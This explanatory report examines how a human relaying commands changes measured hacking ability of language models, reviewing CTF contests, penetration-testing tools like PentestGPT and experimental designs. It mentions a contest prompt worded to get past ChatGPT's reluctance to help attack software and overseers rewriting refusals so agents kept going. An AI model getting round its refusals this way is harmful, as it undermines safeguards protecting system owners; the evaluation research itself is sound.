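# How much human-mediated execution hides the offensive capability of language models

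## What does the human do when a language model only gives the instructions?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and code and uses them to produce new text. Much of computing runs on text, including programs, commands and error messages, so a model can write what a hacker would type. In some tests of hacking ability, software runs each of the model's commands automatically and returns the output to the model, which is called direct execution. In others, a person called the human relay reads the model's instructions, runs them by hand and reports the result. Developers use tests like these to judge how dangerous a model is, so they need to know whether the human relay reduces the model's ability, increases it or leaves it about the same.

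A language model by itself only answers. Engineers make it act by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its prompts, its tools, a memory of earlier steps and a control loop that runs until some stopping point. A model with a scaffold is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as systems "that can act in the world with limited human oversight". *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Many agents skip some of these. During execution an action takes effect on a machine, and during observation the result comes back. A human relay takes over those two stages and, in principle, leaves the other six to the model.

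### Why hacking goes round in a loop

Most of the evidence on hacking ability comes from practice attacks and from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to a 1993 competition at the DEF CON hacker conference. Common subjects include cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Anyone who produces the right flag has solved the challenge, so CTFs are easy to score.

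The practice attacks are penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Three of the seven definitions under *penetration testing* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mention that assessors work under specific constraints. One such constraint is the scope, the agreed set of systems that the tester may touch. A penetration test has no flag to mark its end. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models change this work, notes that testers must decide which leads to follow, when the evidence supports a finding, and whether the next action is within the scope.

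Nobody can write out the whole attack in advance in either exercise, because the attacker starts without knowing the system. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes security work as a cycle in which practitioners run commands, interpret the feedback and refine their strategy. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing shows the process as four phases (planning, discovery, attack, reporting), with an arrow leading back from attack to discovery. A successful attack often yields only a little access, or only some new knowledge of the network, which the tester then uses to look further.

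Conventional security software automates parts of this work but doesn't use the results to decide what to do next. A vulnerability scanner works through predefined patterns, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) places such tools low on a six-level autonomy scale, below agents that adjust their strategy as they go. According to NIST's guide, scanning for network services is highly automated, but "interpretation of the scanned data is not". A language model can do some of that interpretation if it receives the data.

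### One harmless loop, run twice

Suppose a tester owns a practice network, cut off from the internet, with a single machine on it, and wants to know what that machine does. Under direct execution, the model first writes a command that checks which of the machine's ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen for connections) answer. The scaffold runs the command and passes the output to the model. Two ports answer, one with the number that web servers normally use and one with an unfamiliar number. The model's next command connects to the unfamiliar port and records the greeting that comes back, which security testers call a banner. According to NIST, a banner can include the type and version of the program behind the port and sometimes the operating system, though a cautious administrator can alter it. If this banner names a print-queue program, the model might next check that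 program's status page or look for other evidence that the banner is accurate. Either choice depends on the banner, which the model did not have one round earlier.

When a language model only gives the instructions, a person does what an automated scaffold would otherwise do. The person copies each command from a chat window into a terminal, runs it, and pastes the output back. If the person is a verbatim relay, who runs every command as given and returns every output in full, the model receives what the scaffold would have sent it, apart from delays and occasional copying errors.

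The person running the commands can change the result by leaving out some of the output or adding to it. Someone who finds the output tedious and pastes only the line about the web server leaves the unfamiliar port out of the model's input, so nobody reads the banner. Another person pastes everything and adds that print programs of that age often have a revealing status page, which is expertise the model may not have had. Both people might say afterwards that they had just run the commands.

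### Five jobs for one person

The person at the keyboard can hold any of five jobs:

1. Run the commands. This takes time and some care, but no judgement about the target.
2. Choose what output to report. Pasting everything is one choice; a summary, a single error message or a screenshot with the top cut off is another.
3. Steer. A hint, a correction or a new target changes what the model does next.
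4. Check or refuse a step. The person reads a command before running it and declines if it looks destructive or falls outside the agreed scope.
5. Decide when to stop. Somebody has to call the attempt a success, a failure or a waste of further time.

A human who relays text verbatim does the first job, does the second as mechanically as possible, and needs a fixed rule for the fifth. In one description of their procedure, Shao and colleagues counted three incorrect outputs in a row as a failure. Under this rule, a model that would have succeeded on its fourth try scores zero.

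A person can also do a good deal of the thinking and little of the typing. Yu and colleagues sorted their participants' contributions into six types of intervention: approve, steer, check, correct, inform and constrain. ("Check" here means asking the model for information or verification, which is narrower than the checking in the list above.) None of the six covers running the model's commands. The participants worked with Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands itself.

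One team in the 2023 language-model contest at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, came closest to declaring that its members would relay the model's instructions verbatim. New York University hosted the contest, which Shao and colleagues studied. The team opened its prompts by telling ChatGPT, "I am simply a vessel to provide you information". The prompt asked for instructions without explanations and ruled out asking the human to do any debugging. In effect, it limited the students to reporting results and doing menial tasks, such as running the program or entering particular values.

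That prompt is evidence of what the team intended, but only weak evidence of what it did. The contest rules told participants to give the model hints, and participants could also search the web and talk among themselves. Shao and colleagues also understood the prompt's wording as a way around ChatGPT's reluctance to help attack software. Still, one challenge from the contest is a fair example of relay work. The solver had to run a program and enter a string of twelve characters in a certain format. ChatGPT derived the format from the program's code, and the teams ran the program and entered the string.

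### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Researchers often label these arrangements "human in the loop", a term too broad to show much about what the person did. Shao and colleagues used it for at least two things in one paper. In their introduction, the person acts almost as a verbatim relay, copying the challenge into the chat, running the script that comes back and returning any error messages. In their evaluation procedure, people with CTF expertise supply hints, leading questions and corrections when an answer is wrong. The contest itself was looser still, since it allowed outside help.

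The human's role varied in the same way at the later CSAW contests. Xi and colleagues describe two student teams from 2025 that both worked under the human-in-the-loop label. One had the model list likely weaknesses and several ways to proceed; the students then picked the most feasible route, ran it and verified the result. The other team required each reply to consist of a one-sentence summary, two ranked guesses and exactly one next input. A student entered that input, reported what the program had printed and asked for the next single step. This second team mostly relayed messages between the model and the program, although somebody had to devise the reply format, which was also a contribution.

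Xi and colleagues demand conversation logs and agent records because a captured flag looks the same in all these cases. It doesn't show whether the model's ability, human steering or the division of labour produced the success. They list the difficulty of separating the model's contribution from the person's skill with tools as a typical problem for the human-in-the-loop category.

### From chat advice to full autonomy

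Graded scales for sharing work between people and machines are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operating undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Other scales are named after the agent's role, so the same name can mean different things. In the tables of *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an AI "consultant" contributes only when a human invokes it, whereas a user "consultant" advises an agent that has already taken the initiative.

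The categories from the CSAW contests and the 2026 penetration-testing study are more useful for hacking, because they come from people doing the work. The table sorts them by who chooses the next step and who carries it out.

| Setup | Defined by | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistance | Yu and colleagues | The person | The person, with explanations, commands or code from the model |
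| Subtask delegation | Yu and colleagues | The person picks each task | The model, within that task |
| Joint decision making | Yu and colleagues | Both, through repeated exchange | Left open |
| Goal-level delegation | Yu and colleagues | The model, within a goal, scope and limits from the person | The model, while the person supervises |
| Human-in-the-loop | Xi and colleagues | Both | The person |
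| Hybrid | Xi and colleagues | Both, with explicit handovers | Both |
| Autonomous framework | Xi and colleagues | The model | The agent; people may start, stop or watch it |

Xi and colleagues are strict about what counts in the last row. They excluded a supposedly autonomous run because a person had typed in a hint that named the weaknesses to exploit. The agent captured the flag after the hint, but nobody could tell from the record what it could have found unaided. The rule only bars human help once solving has begun. People still shape an autonomous run beforehand, when they write the prompts and pick the tools.

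The table has no row for the verbatim relay, where the model chooses every step and a person only carries them out. Other scales also fit this case poorly. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels, from recommendations only (Level 0), through a copilot that assists a human (Level 1) and partial independence with approval at critical points (Level 2), to end-to-end autonomy (Level 3). A model that directs an entire attack through a verbatim relay would count as Level 0 because it takes no action itself, even if it made every decision. Shahriar and colleagues state that their levels describe a system's authority, and that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model. A low level is therefore not evidence of a weak model.

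### Why evaluators put a person there

The most obvious reason a human had to carry out the instructions is that early chat models couldn't. In the 2023 contest, every team used ChatGPT and passed files, code and error messages to it themselves. Shao and colleagues dropped four web challenges from their own human-in-the-loop evaluation because the models couldn't access them. One model in their automated tests, Mixtral, also lacked function calling, the feature that lets a model's output trigger a tool.

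The automated version built by Shao and colleagues shows roughly how much software it takes to replace the person. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had tools for running commands, creating files, taking compiled programs apart and testing whether a flag was correct. Whenever the model paused for input, a stock message told it to carry on using its best judgement. Shao and colleagues added a tool for giving up after they found that a stuck model would otherwise keep restating that it had made no progress. A run ended when the model solved the challenge or gave up, when the conversation became too long for the model to process, or after 30 rounds. Software ran the commands, reported the output and ended the run, with no person guiding the model. The description includes no step at which anyone approved a command before it ran.

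The need for containment is another reason to prefer a human relay. Shao and colleagues ran the model's commands inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and reset it before each new attempt. A second container hosted any network service a challenge needed. Yu and colleagues gave each of their 40 participants a separate copy of an attack machine and a target network. Building such an environment takes work, but skipping it is risky. NIST warns that penetration testing can damage systems or put them out of action, and that even experienced testers cannot remove the risk entirely. An evaluator without such an environment can instead have a person check each command before running it, though people in that position may not catch much.

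Other studies include a person because the person is the subject. Yu and colleagues argue that what a system achieves alone does not show what happens when human testers use it. They want to know the uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without one. The hints, corrections and refusals are part of what the researchers want to measure, so relaying the model's instructions verbatim would spoil the experiment.

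By late 2026, a lack of tools was mostly no longer a reason to have a human carry out a model's instructions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Amazon announced the commercial availability of an autonomous penetration-testing service in March of that year, and only 8.8% of the 159 model users surveyed by Yu and colleagues relied mainly on a chat interface. Evaluators who use a human relay with a current model usually do so by choice, either out of caution or because the study is about the human.

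## How can the effect of the human relay be measured?

An evaluator can measure how the person affects the score by running the same tasks with the same model in four ways. Each group of runs is called an arm. The scores in this table are invented and show the share of tasks solved.

| Arm | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person | The person | 20% |
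| Direct execution | The model | Software | 50% |
| Verbatim relay | The model | The person | 35% |
| Free collaboration | Both | The person | 60% |

Two subtractions give the quantities of interest:

- Hidden ability = direct score − verbatim-relay score
- Value of steering = collaboration score − verbatim-relay score

In the example, relaying hides 15 points of the model's ability and steering adds 25. A study with only the direct and collaboration arms would find that people add 10 points and miss the loss from relaying. Those 10 points are the value of steering minus the hidden ability, and many other pairs of values give the same difference. If steering adds 10 points and relaying hides none, an evaluator can test the model through a verbatim relay without understating its ability. If steering adds 40 and relaying hides 30, the same test understates its ability by 30 points.

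The person-alone arm is used to measure uplift (60 − 20 = 40 points here) and to avoid crediting the model with tasks the person could have solved anyway.

Research on teamwork between people and AI usually compares three arms: the human alone, the AI alone, and both together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating pool of such experiments, found that the combination did better than people alone but did not beat the better of the two partners. Three arms make it hard to tell why. The people may have contributed very little, or contributed a lot and lost about as much in passing things along. In hacking tests, a verbatim-relay arm would tell these two cases apart.

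### How relaying loses ability

A person works more slowly than a scaffold, so in a fixed number of hours the model gets fewer steps and fewer fresh attempts. People also give up early. Xi and colleagues used a language model to sort 48 human-in-the-loop conversations from the 2025 CSAW contest by how heavily the person depended on the AI. The 29 most dependent conversations lasted 1.79 rounds on average, compared with 10.29 for the seven in which the person and the model reasoned together. Some of the short conversations presumably ended because the model solved the challenge quickly, but two rounds give a model little chance to try something, see the result and adjust, which hacking depends on.

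The person relaying messages can also lose information by mistyping a command or trimming an output. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured what happens when software drops information in a similar way. He gave six models the same safety tests directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold split each question into pieces for separate calls to the model and often dropped the multiple-choice options in the process. Safety scores through that scaffold were 7.3 percentage points lower than with direct prompting, while scores through the other two stayed within two points of it.

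These tests covered traits such as bias and truthfulness, so the 7.3 points don't measure the size of the effect in hacking. The variation between models is a bigger problem for evaluators who know that a relay trims the output, because they can't correct for the lost text by adding a standard number of points. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold that dropped the options lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

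Poor prompts also reduce how much a model achieves. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, logged the conversations of 38 people with an AI assistant during a 24-hour university CTF. Participants with more AI experience used deliberate prompting techniques more often and succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for less experienced users. Some of that gap probably reflects other skills. People on the weakest teams often sent the whole challenge repeatedly in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. This "answer shopping" was not equivalent to making fresh attempts, because the failed ones remained in the model's input.

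These losses would show up in different arms. A verbatim relay is not allowed to trim output or write prompts, so losses from those faults would appear in the collaboration arm, where they lower the value of steering. That value is the benefit of good steering minus the harm of bad steering. A perfect verbatim relay with as many steps and attempts as the scaffold would hide no ability, so hidden ability, as the first subtraction defines it, comes from copying errors, fatigue, giving up and lack of time.

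### Why small losses matter in long attacks

Suppose that 1% of relayed outputs lose a fact the model needs, each independently of the others. The probability that no output in a 100-step attack loses such a fact is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 10-step attack, it is about 90%.

If a model solves half of its tasks under direct execution, and any lost fact makes a run fail, then through this relay it would solve about 45% of 10-step tasks and about 18% of 100-step tasks. The relay would hide 5 percentage points of ability on the shorter tasks and 32 on the longer ones, even though the person makes errors at the same rate. The 15 hidden points in the invented example correspond to tasks of roughly 35 steps.

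It is too pessimistic to assume that every lost fact makes a run fail, because a model can run a command again or find the same fact elsewhere. If it recovers from half of the losses, its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. Errors may also cluster. A tired person might drop five outputs in one run and none in the next four, which spoils fewer runs than dropping one in each. The 37% is therefore unreliable as a forecast, but the gap between direct execution and a verbatim relay should still widen as tasks get longer. An evaluator can check this by including both short and long tasks.

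### How a person raises the score

A person can know things that the model doesn't. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the person who wrote the challenges reviewed a sample of the logs and saw that expert players gave the assistant their own hypotheses, along with error messages and details of the environment. One high-scoring team told it that "there appears to be intentional delay in server ping response". An observation like that can point the model towards the right kind of weakness.

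People can also abandon a dead end. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *PentestGPT* that the models of that year kept working on whatever came up most recently and lost track of earlier results. A tester who remembers an unexplored service from an hour ago can send the model back to it. The same models sometimes invented tools that did not exist. A person who knows the field can point this out at once, but the model alone would have to work it out from error messages.

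The effect of a human relay depends on the person. In the logs that Tang and colleagues collected, people with little CTF knowledge tended to follow the model into a wrong approach and keep iterating on it. A collaboration score therefore describes a model together with a particular group of users, and a study should report how skilled those users were.

An operator can easily give this sort of help without meaning to, and a viewer might easily mistake it for relaying. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) examines a demonstration of PentestGPT, a tool built by Deng and colleagues, in which a person carries out the tool's suggestions. The operator worked out unaided that a firewall was causing a failure and chose the most useful part of the terminal output to pass on. He also read an exploit (code that takes advantage of a weakness) and turned it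 into a working script without consulting the tool.

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tracked such help by counting human interventions separately from ordinary interactions. On tasks that involved guessing or cracking passwords, they recorded 11 interventions and 15 interactions for PentestGPT, and one intervention and 12 interactions for PenHeal, another penetration-testing system also running on GPT-4. The same count could be used to check that a verbatim-relay arm was free of such help, since there should be no interventions in that arm.

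### What the arms must share

The subtractions only mean something if the arms differ in the person's role and in nothing else. At a minimum, an evaluator has to hold these equal:

- The model version. Providers update their models, sometimes in the middle of a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to pin one version.
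- The tools. If the scaffold has a debugger and internet search, the relay's machine needs both.
- Time or steps. A slower arm cannot match a faster one on both. Equal steps isolate the errors in relaying, while equal hours also count the person's slowness as a loss, so it makes sense to report the gap each way.
- The token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write.
- The number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 66% of the time, so one attempt through a relay is no match for three under direct execution.
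- The handling of refusals. The same opening prompt should go to the model in every arm, and refusals need a separate count from failures.

Refusals need this care because they depend heavily on wording. In the competition logs, 91% of the errors caused by the models' safety restrictions occurred in conversations with users who had little AI experience. One of these users had asked for a target's social security number. An evaluator who let each relay phrase the request would partly be measuring the relay's skill at wording it.

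The scoring rule also has to match. When Gringras rescored answers with a simple keyword test for refusals instead of a language model judge, four of five exploratory findings newly appeared, reversed or became too large. The problem is worse for penetration tests than for CTFs, because penetration tests have no flag and somebody has to decide whether a partial result counts.

Tests in which the model acts directly also need a log of human interventions. In the tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), human overseers generally gave the agents no help but sometimes stepped in. In one case, a person scrolled a web page so that the model's typing would work. Overseers also replaced refusals with a sentence in which the model announced a plan. This small change was usually enough to get the model to continue, so it can turn a failure into a success.

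Random assignment addresses a different problem, self-selection. The teams that Xi and colleagues studied chose how much autonomy to give the model, and Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the higher completion rates of the more autonomous teams to autonomy alone. Those teams may have had better engineers. If the evaluator randomly assigns people to relay or collaborate, skill should even out across the groups, given enough people.

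Then the participants have to keep to their roles. This is easier to check for a verbatim relay than for the person-alone arm, because software can record the terminal and compare its text with what the person pasted. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants without AI access may use commercial AI tools after hours. This would raise the person-alone score and make the uplift look smaller than it is.

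### How many runs it takes

Two arms will rarely get exactly the same score, even if the person makes no difference. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 50%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of runs in each arm is then

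n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.30)² ≈ 90.3

which rounds up to 91. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle term measures how much single runs vary, and the last is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs.

The same formula shows what the invented example would require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, so the table gives results for both levels.

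| Comparison | Gap | Runs per arm, 5% level | Runs per arm, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (50%) and verbatim relay (35%) | 15 points | 167 | 283 |
| Collaboration (60%) and verbatim relay (35%) | 25 points | 59 | 100 |
| Collaboration (60%) and direct (50%) | 10 points | 385 | 653 |

The comparison without a relay arm needs the largest sample of the three, because the loss and the gain partly cancel, leaving only a small difference to detect. Testing whether the hidden ability is larger for one kind of task or person than for another requires an even larger sample. According to the same guidelines, detecting such an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect.

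All of these figures assume independent runs. Ten people who each relay ten runs do not supply 100 independent results, since a person who is careless in one run is likely to be careless in the others. If the correlation between two runs by the same person is 0.1, the usual correction for ten runs per person multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises it from 91 runs to about 173. It is therefore better to spread the runs over more people, with fewer runs each.

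The labour of relaying is considerable but not prohibitive. Tang and colleagues measured a median delay of 23 seconds between a suggested command and the user's reply with the output. At that rate, 167 runs of 100 steps would take about 107 hours.

A smaller study can be worth running to see how relaying goes wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that rules about statistical power apply less strictly to descriptive work, although a larger study will capture more of the interactions that matter. A dozen closely observed relay runs could show which outputs people trim, but they could not establish that relaying hides 15 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* rightly asks researchers to state what their experiment was large enough to detect.

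### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have tested the same model on the same hacking tasks both with direct execution and with a human relaying its commands verbatim. Several have run part of this comparison.

Deng and colleagues came closest to a pure relay. They recruited certified penetration testers and told them to run the model's commands unaltered, even when they could see a clear error, and to report the results without comment. The procedure still left some room for expertise. Testers used their own knowledge to operate graphical tools, described to the model what they had done, and put non-text results into words. When a command failed because it was written for a different version of a tool, they judged whether it would have worked on the older version and adjusted it. The study had no direct-execution arm because Deng and colleagues considered the models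 unable to carry out operations by themselves.

Isozaki and colleagues set stricter rules for the human relay. They allowed five attempts on most steps and required the relay to send the full source of a web page, whereas Deng and colleagues had not specified what to send. They still described human involvement as high. After a failed step, they also gave the model the correct commands and the expected outcome so that they could test the later steps. This is a sensible way to find a model's weak points, but the model therefore started many steps from a position it had not reached itself. They did not test the models without a human relay either.

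In Tang and colleagues' study, people and autonomous agents attempted the same 17 newly written challenges with access to the same three Claude models, but there was no verbatim-relay arm. The agents also had different tools from the participants' assistant and up to three attempts per challenge with each model.

Many participants in this study ended up relaying anyway. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they typically ran it straight away and replied with the output. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands after review. The challenge author described such users as essentially an interface between the AI and the system. The free-collaboration arm therefore contains long stretches of near-verbatim relaying. Sorting the logs by how much each person steered would give an easy first estimate of the value of steering, but a biased one,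 because the people with the least to add were probably also the most likely to just paste.

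## What did comparisons with the models of 2023 and 2024 find?

The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. These models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so their scores don't show what a current model can do. The comparisons still help to separate relaying from steering, as long as the reader keeps track of what changed between the arms.

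### A better scaffold, with a person still at the keyboard

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT because the models they tested through a human relay kept losing track of earlier results. The tool divides the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with a language model. The reasoning module keeps a plan of the whole test and picks the next task. The generation module turns that task into exact commands, starting a fresh conversation each time so that the rest of the test doesn't interfere. The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code. A person runs the commands and returns the results.

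The plan is a task tree, which the model reads and writes as an indented list. For a machine with three open ports, the list might have an entry for the port scan and a branch for each service, with smaller tasks underneath marked as completed, failed or still to do. The reasoning module updates the tree after each result. It then checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, since the output of one command shouldn't change the whole plan. If anything else has changed, the model has to correct the update. The module then lists the open tasks and recommends the most promising one.

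On one practice machine, the attacker had to combine two services, one that accepted uploaded files and one that displayed them. GPT-4 without PentestGPT found the weakness in the upload service but never connected it to the other service. PentestGPT switched between the two services, found that they held the same files, and got in.

Deng and colleagues measured progress on 13 practice machines, which they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. The table shows how many sub-tasks each combination completed.

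| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model through ordinary chat | 42 | 87 |
| Model inside PentestGPT | 50 | 138 |

The tool's best-known result, a 228.6% improvement over GPT-3.5, is the increase from 42 to 138. It therefore combines a new scaffold with a stronger model:

138 ÷ 42 = (87 ÷ 42) × (138 ÷ 87) ≈ 2.07 × 1.59

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 roughly doubled the number of sub-tasks completed. The scaffold added another 58.6% with GPT-4, but only eight sub-tasks, or 19%, with GPT-3.5. The 58.6% figure is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 95 sub-tasks for GPT-4 without the scaffold instead of 87, which would reduce the gain to 45%.

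None of this measures the effect of the human relay, because a person carried out the commands in all four cases. PentestGPT also lets its user steer it by questioning the reasoning module and correcting the task tree.

Deng and colleagues removed the modules one at a time. Without the reasoning module and its tree, the GPT-4 version completed 74 sub-tasks instead of 138, fewer than plain GPT-4. Without the parsing module, it completed 115. This smaller drop suggests that condensing the output helped slightly. These models could only take in a limited amount of text, so a person relaying long outputs may have helped them by shortening the text sensibly.

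By August 2026, PentestGPT, the tool that Deng and colleagues had first published, ran by default with no human in the loop and kept the older design as a legacy mode. The software directory dev.co dates version 1.0.0 to 24 December 2025. According to PentestGPT's website, the old version needed manual input at each step, while the new agent works from the first scan to the captured flag. The website still advertises the 228.6% gain next to the autonomous agent, although the figure comes from the version that needed manual input.

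*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the old copilot with four autonomous systems on the same 13 machines. With GPT-4o, the copilot took full control of five machines, and the autonomous systems each took between four and six. This is only weak evidence about relaying, because the systems also differed in their prompts, tools and way of planning.

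### Two workflows that don't quite match

Shao and colleagues built both a human-in-the-loop workflow and an automated one in early 2024, so their paper appears to offer the comparison that PentestGPT lacked. In the automated workflow, GPT-4 solved 12 of 26 CTF challenges (46%), GPT-3.5 solved six and Mixtral solved five. A different table lists 11 of 21 (52%) for GPT-4. The six-point difference is not a reliable measure of what the person contributed, because the two rates are based on different numbers of challenges.

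Shao and colleagues label the 11 of 21 result inconsistently. They report it in their section on human-in-the-loop results, but both the text and the table's caption call it the fully automated workflow. The table's key suggests human involvement, because it has one symbol for answers that were correct on the second or third output and another for answers that needed a brief task-specific instruction. The result probably comes from the human-in-the-loop workflow and is mislabeled, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

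The two tables also cover different challenges, since the set of 21 leaves out the four web challenges and one very easy puzzle. GPT-4 solved at least one web challenge automatically, so at most 11 of its 12 successes can be among the 21 challenges that both tables share. On those 21, the score is 11 for what is probably the human arm and at most 11 for the automated one.

The number of attempts also differed. The automated workflow ran each challenge ten times, whereas a person gave up after three wrong outputs in a row, according to one of the paper's descriptions. Shao and colleagues report success rates for five of the six categories of challenge, and these work out to about 32% for a single automated attempt by GPT-4. With one attempt per challenge, GPT-4 would have solved seven or eight of those 24 challenges on average. Repetition therefore contributed a good deal to the 12 successes,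 and the human arm might have done better than the automated one if both had had the same number of attempts.

If it had come out ahead, human steering could have been the reason, and sometimes a little steering was enough to change the result. On one cryptography challenge, DeepSeek Coder, another of the models, could not fix its answer from automatic feedback, but it produced the right code after a person asked it to generate an image with its Python program.

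In the same paper's student contest, eight teams using ChatGPT solved between two and 12 of the 26 challenges, with an average of about six, so automated GPT-4 did as well as the best team. The students could steer ChatGPT and use outside help, which should have given them an advantage, but most of them began with the easiest challenges and worked upwards, and none had software to start each challenge afresh ten times. The result suggests that adding a person doesn't guarantee a higher score, but it can't show that the students held ChatGPT back.

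### Splitting up the task is steering

In *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap between an agent working alone and an agent working with a person. Of the benchmark's 33 tasks, 22 are exercises like those in security courses, and 11 are "real-world" tasks built around publicly known vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024. GPT-4o powered both agents.

| Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with a person |
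|---|---|---|
| 22 course exercises | 27% | 59% |
| 11 real-world tasks | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 | 21% | 64% |

Software ran the commands in both arms, so these numbers don't show that GPT-4o did better with a human relay than without one. The person divided the task into sub-tasks and handed them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task by itself until it judged that it had finished or ran out of steps, then wrote a report. The person read the report and decided what the agent should do next.

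For one exercise, the sub-tasks were to identify the target, get in as a particular user, look for a weak configuration, use it to gain full control, and find the flag. Other instructions responded to what the agent had just done, such as to keep exploring, or to correct a mistake because it had misused a specific weakness and did not yet have full control. The sub-tasks and these instructions are all a fairly strong form of steering. The builders of a benchmark also know the solution already, so they could write better sub-tasks than a tester facing an unfamiliar system. The 64% may therefore be higher than such a tester would achieve.

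Some of the gain may not come from the person. The assisted agent cleared its working memory after every sub-task and carried forward only its report, so the model had less old text to read. Gioacchini and colleagues give this as one reason for the better results. Software could do the same without a person, so the 43-point difference between the agents combines the effect of human steering with an unknown contribution from the scaffold.

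The agent alone solved one of the 11 real-world tasks, and the assisted agent solved eight. Chance is a less likely explanation for this gap, even with so few tasks. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

On the real-world tasks, the agent alone always found the target machine, but it identified the vulnerable application in only about six of the 11 cases and picked the right exploit in about five. It relied too heavily on its network scan and rarely looked more closely at the application itself. When a person set the sub-tasks, the agent found the vulnerability in all 11 cases and successfully exploited nine, although it ran out of steps before finishing one of the nine. Steering helped far less with cryptography, where the agent solved one of four tasks with help and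 none alone, because telling a model to find the key does little if it doesn't know how.

### The nearest thing to removing only the relay

Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, came closest to testing what happens when software replaces a human relay. He ran the experiments in June 2024 on three easy practice machines. All three were released after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so its training data was unlikely to include their published solutions.

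In one arm, a person copied text verbatim between ChatGPT and a terminal, and in the other, GPT-4o ran as an agent. Each approach had two hours per machine, usually enough for two to four runs, and Henke counted the sub-tasks completed in the best run.

| Machine | Sub-tasks | ChatGPT through a person | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devvortex | 26 | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Broker | 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
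| Codify | 27 | 6 (22%) | 7 (26%) |
| All three | 63 | 12 (19%) | 13 (21%) |

The difference is only one sub-task in 63, even though the agent had several other advantages. One part of it made a plan and revised it after each step, and others specialised in particular kinds of weakness. The agent could search the web, look up known vulnerabilities and consult a library of security documents that Henke had assembled. Henke estimated that it could also make at least 210 requests an hour, while ChatGPT allowed 80 messages. If the relay had hidden a lot of ability, removing it and adding these advantages should have let the agent complete more than one extra sub-task.

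A poor scaffold could have cancelled the benefit, though. Henke saw the specialised parts of the agent get stuck repeating a task without reporting back, and sometimes the agent acted as if it already had access to the target when it didn't. One such run cost $41.10, almost half of the $96.20 he spent on the model. The plain chat window may have avoided some of these problems because it had fewer parts that could fail.

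This is not the missing comparison between direct execution and a verbatim relay, for two further reasons. A person still approved the agent's shell commands, although Henke rejected them very rarely and only for safety reasons. Three machines are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, especially because the sub-tasks build on each other, so one early failure can block all the later ones. The result is still evidence against a large effect for this model on these machines.

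### The same weak model, with people and alone

Meta tested how much Llama 3 models help people hack and how well the models attack autonomously. For the first test, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs in other areas. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as an assistant.

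With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved under two minutes on each. None of the differences in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge.

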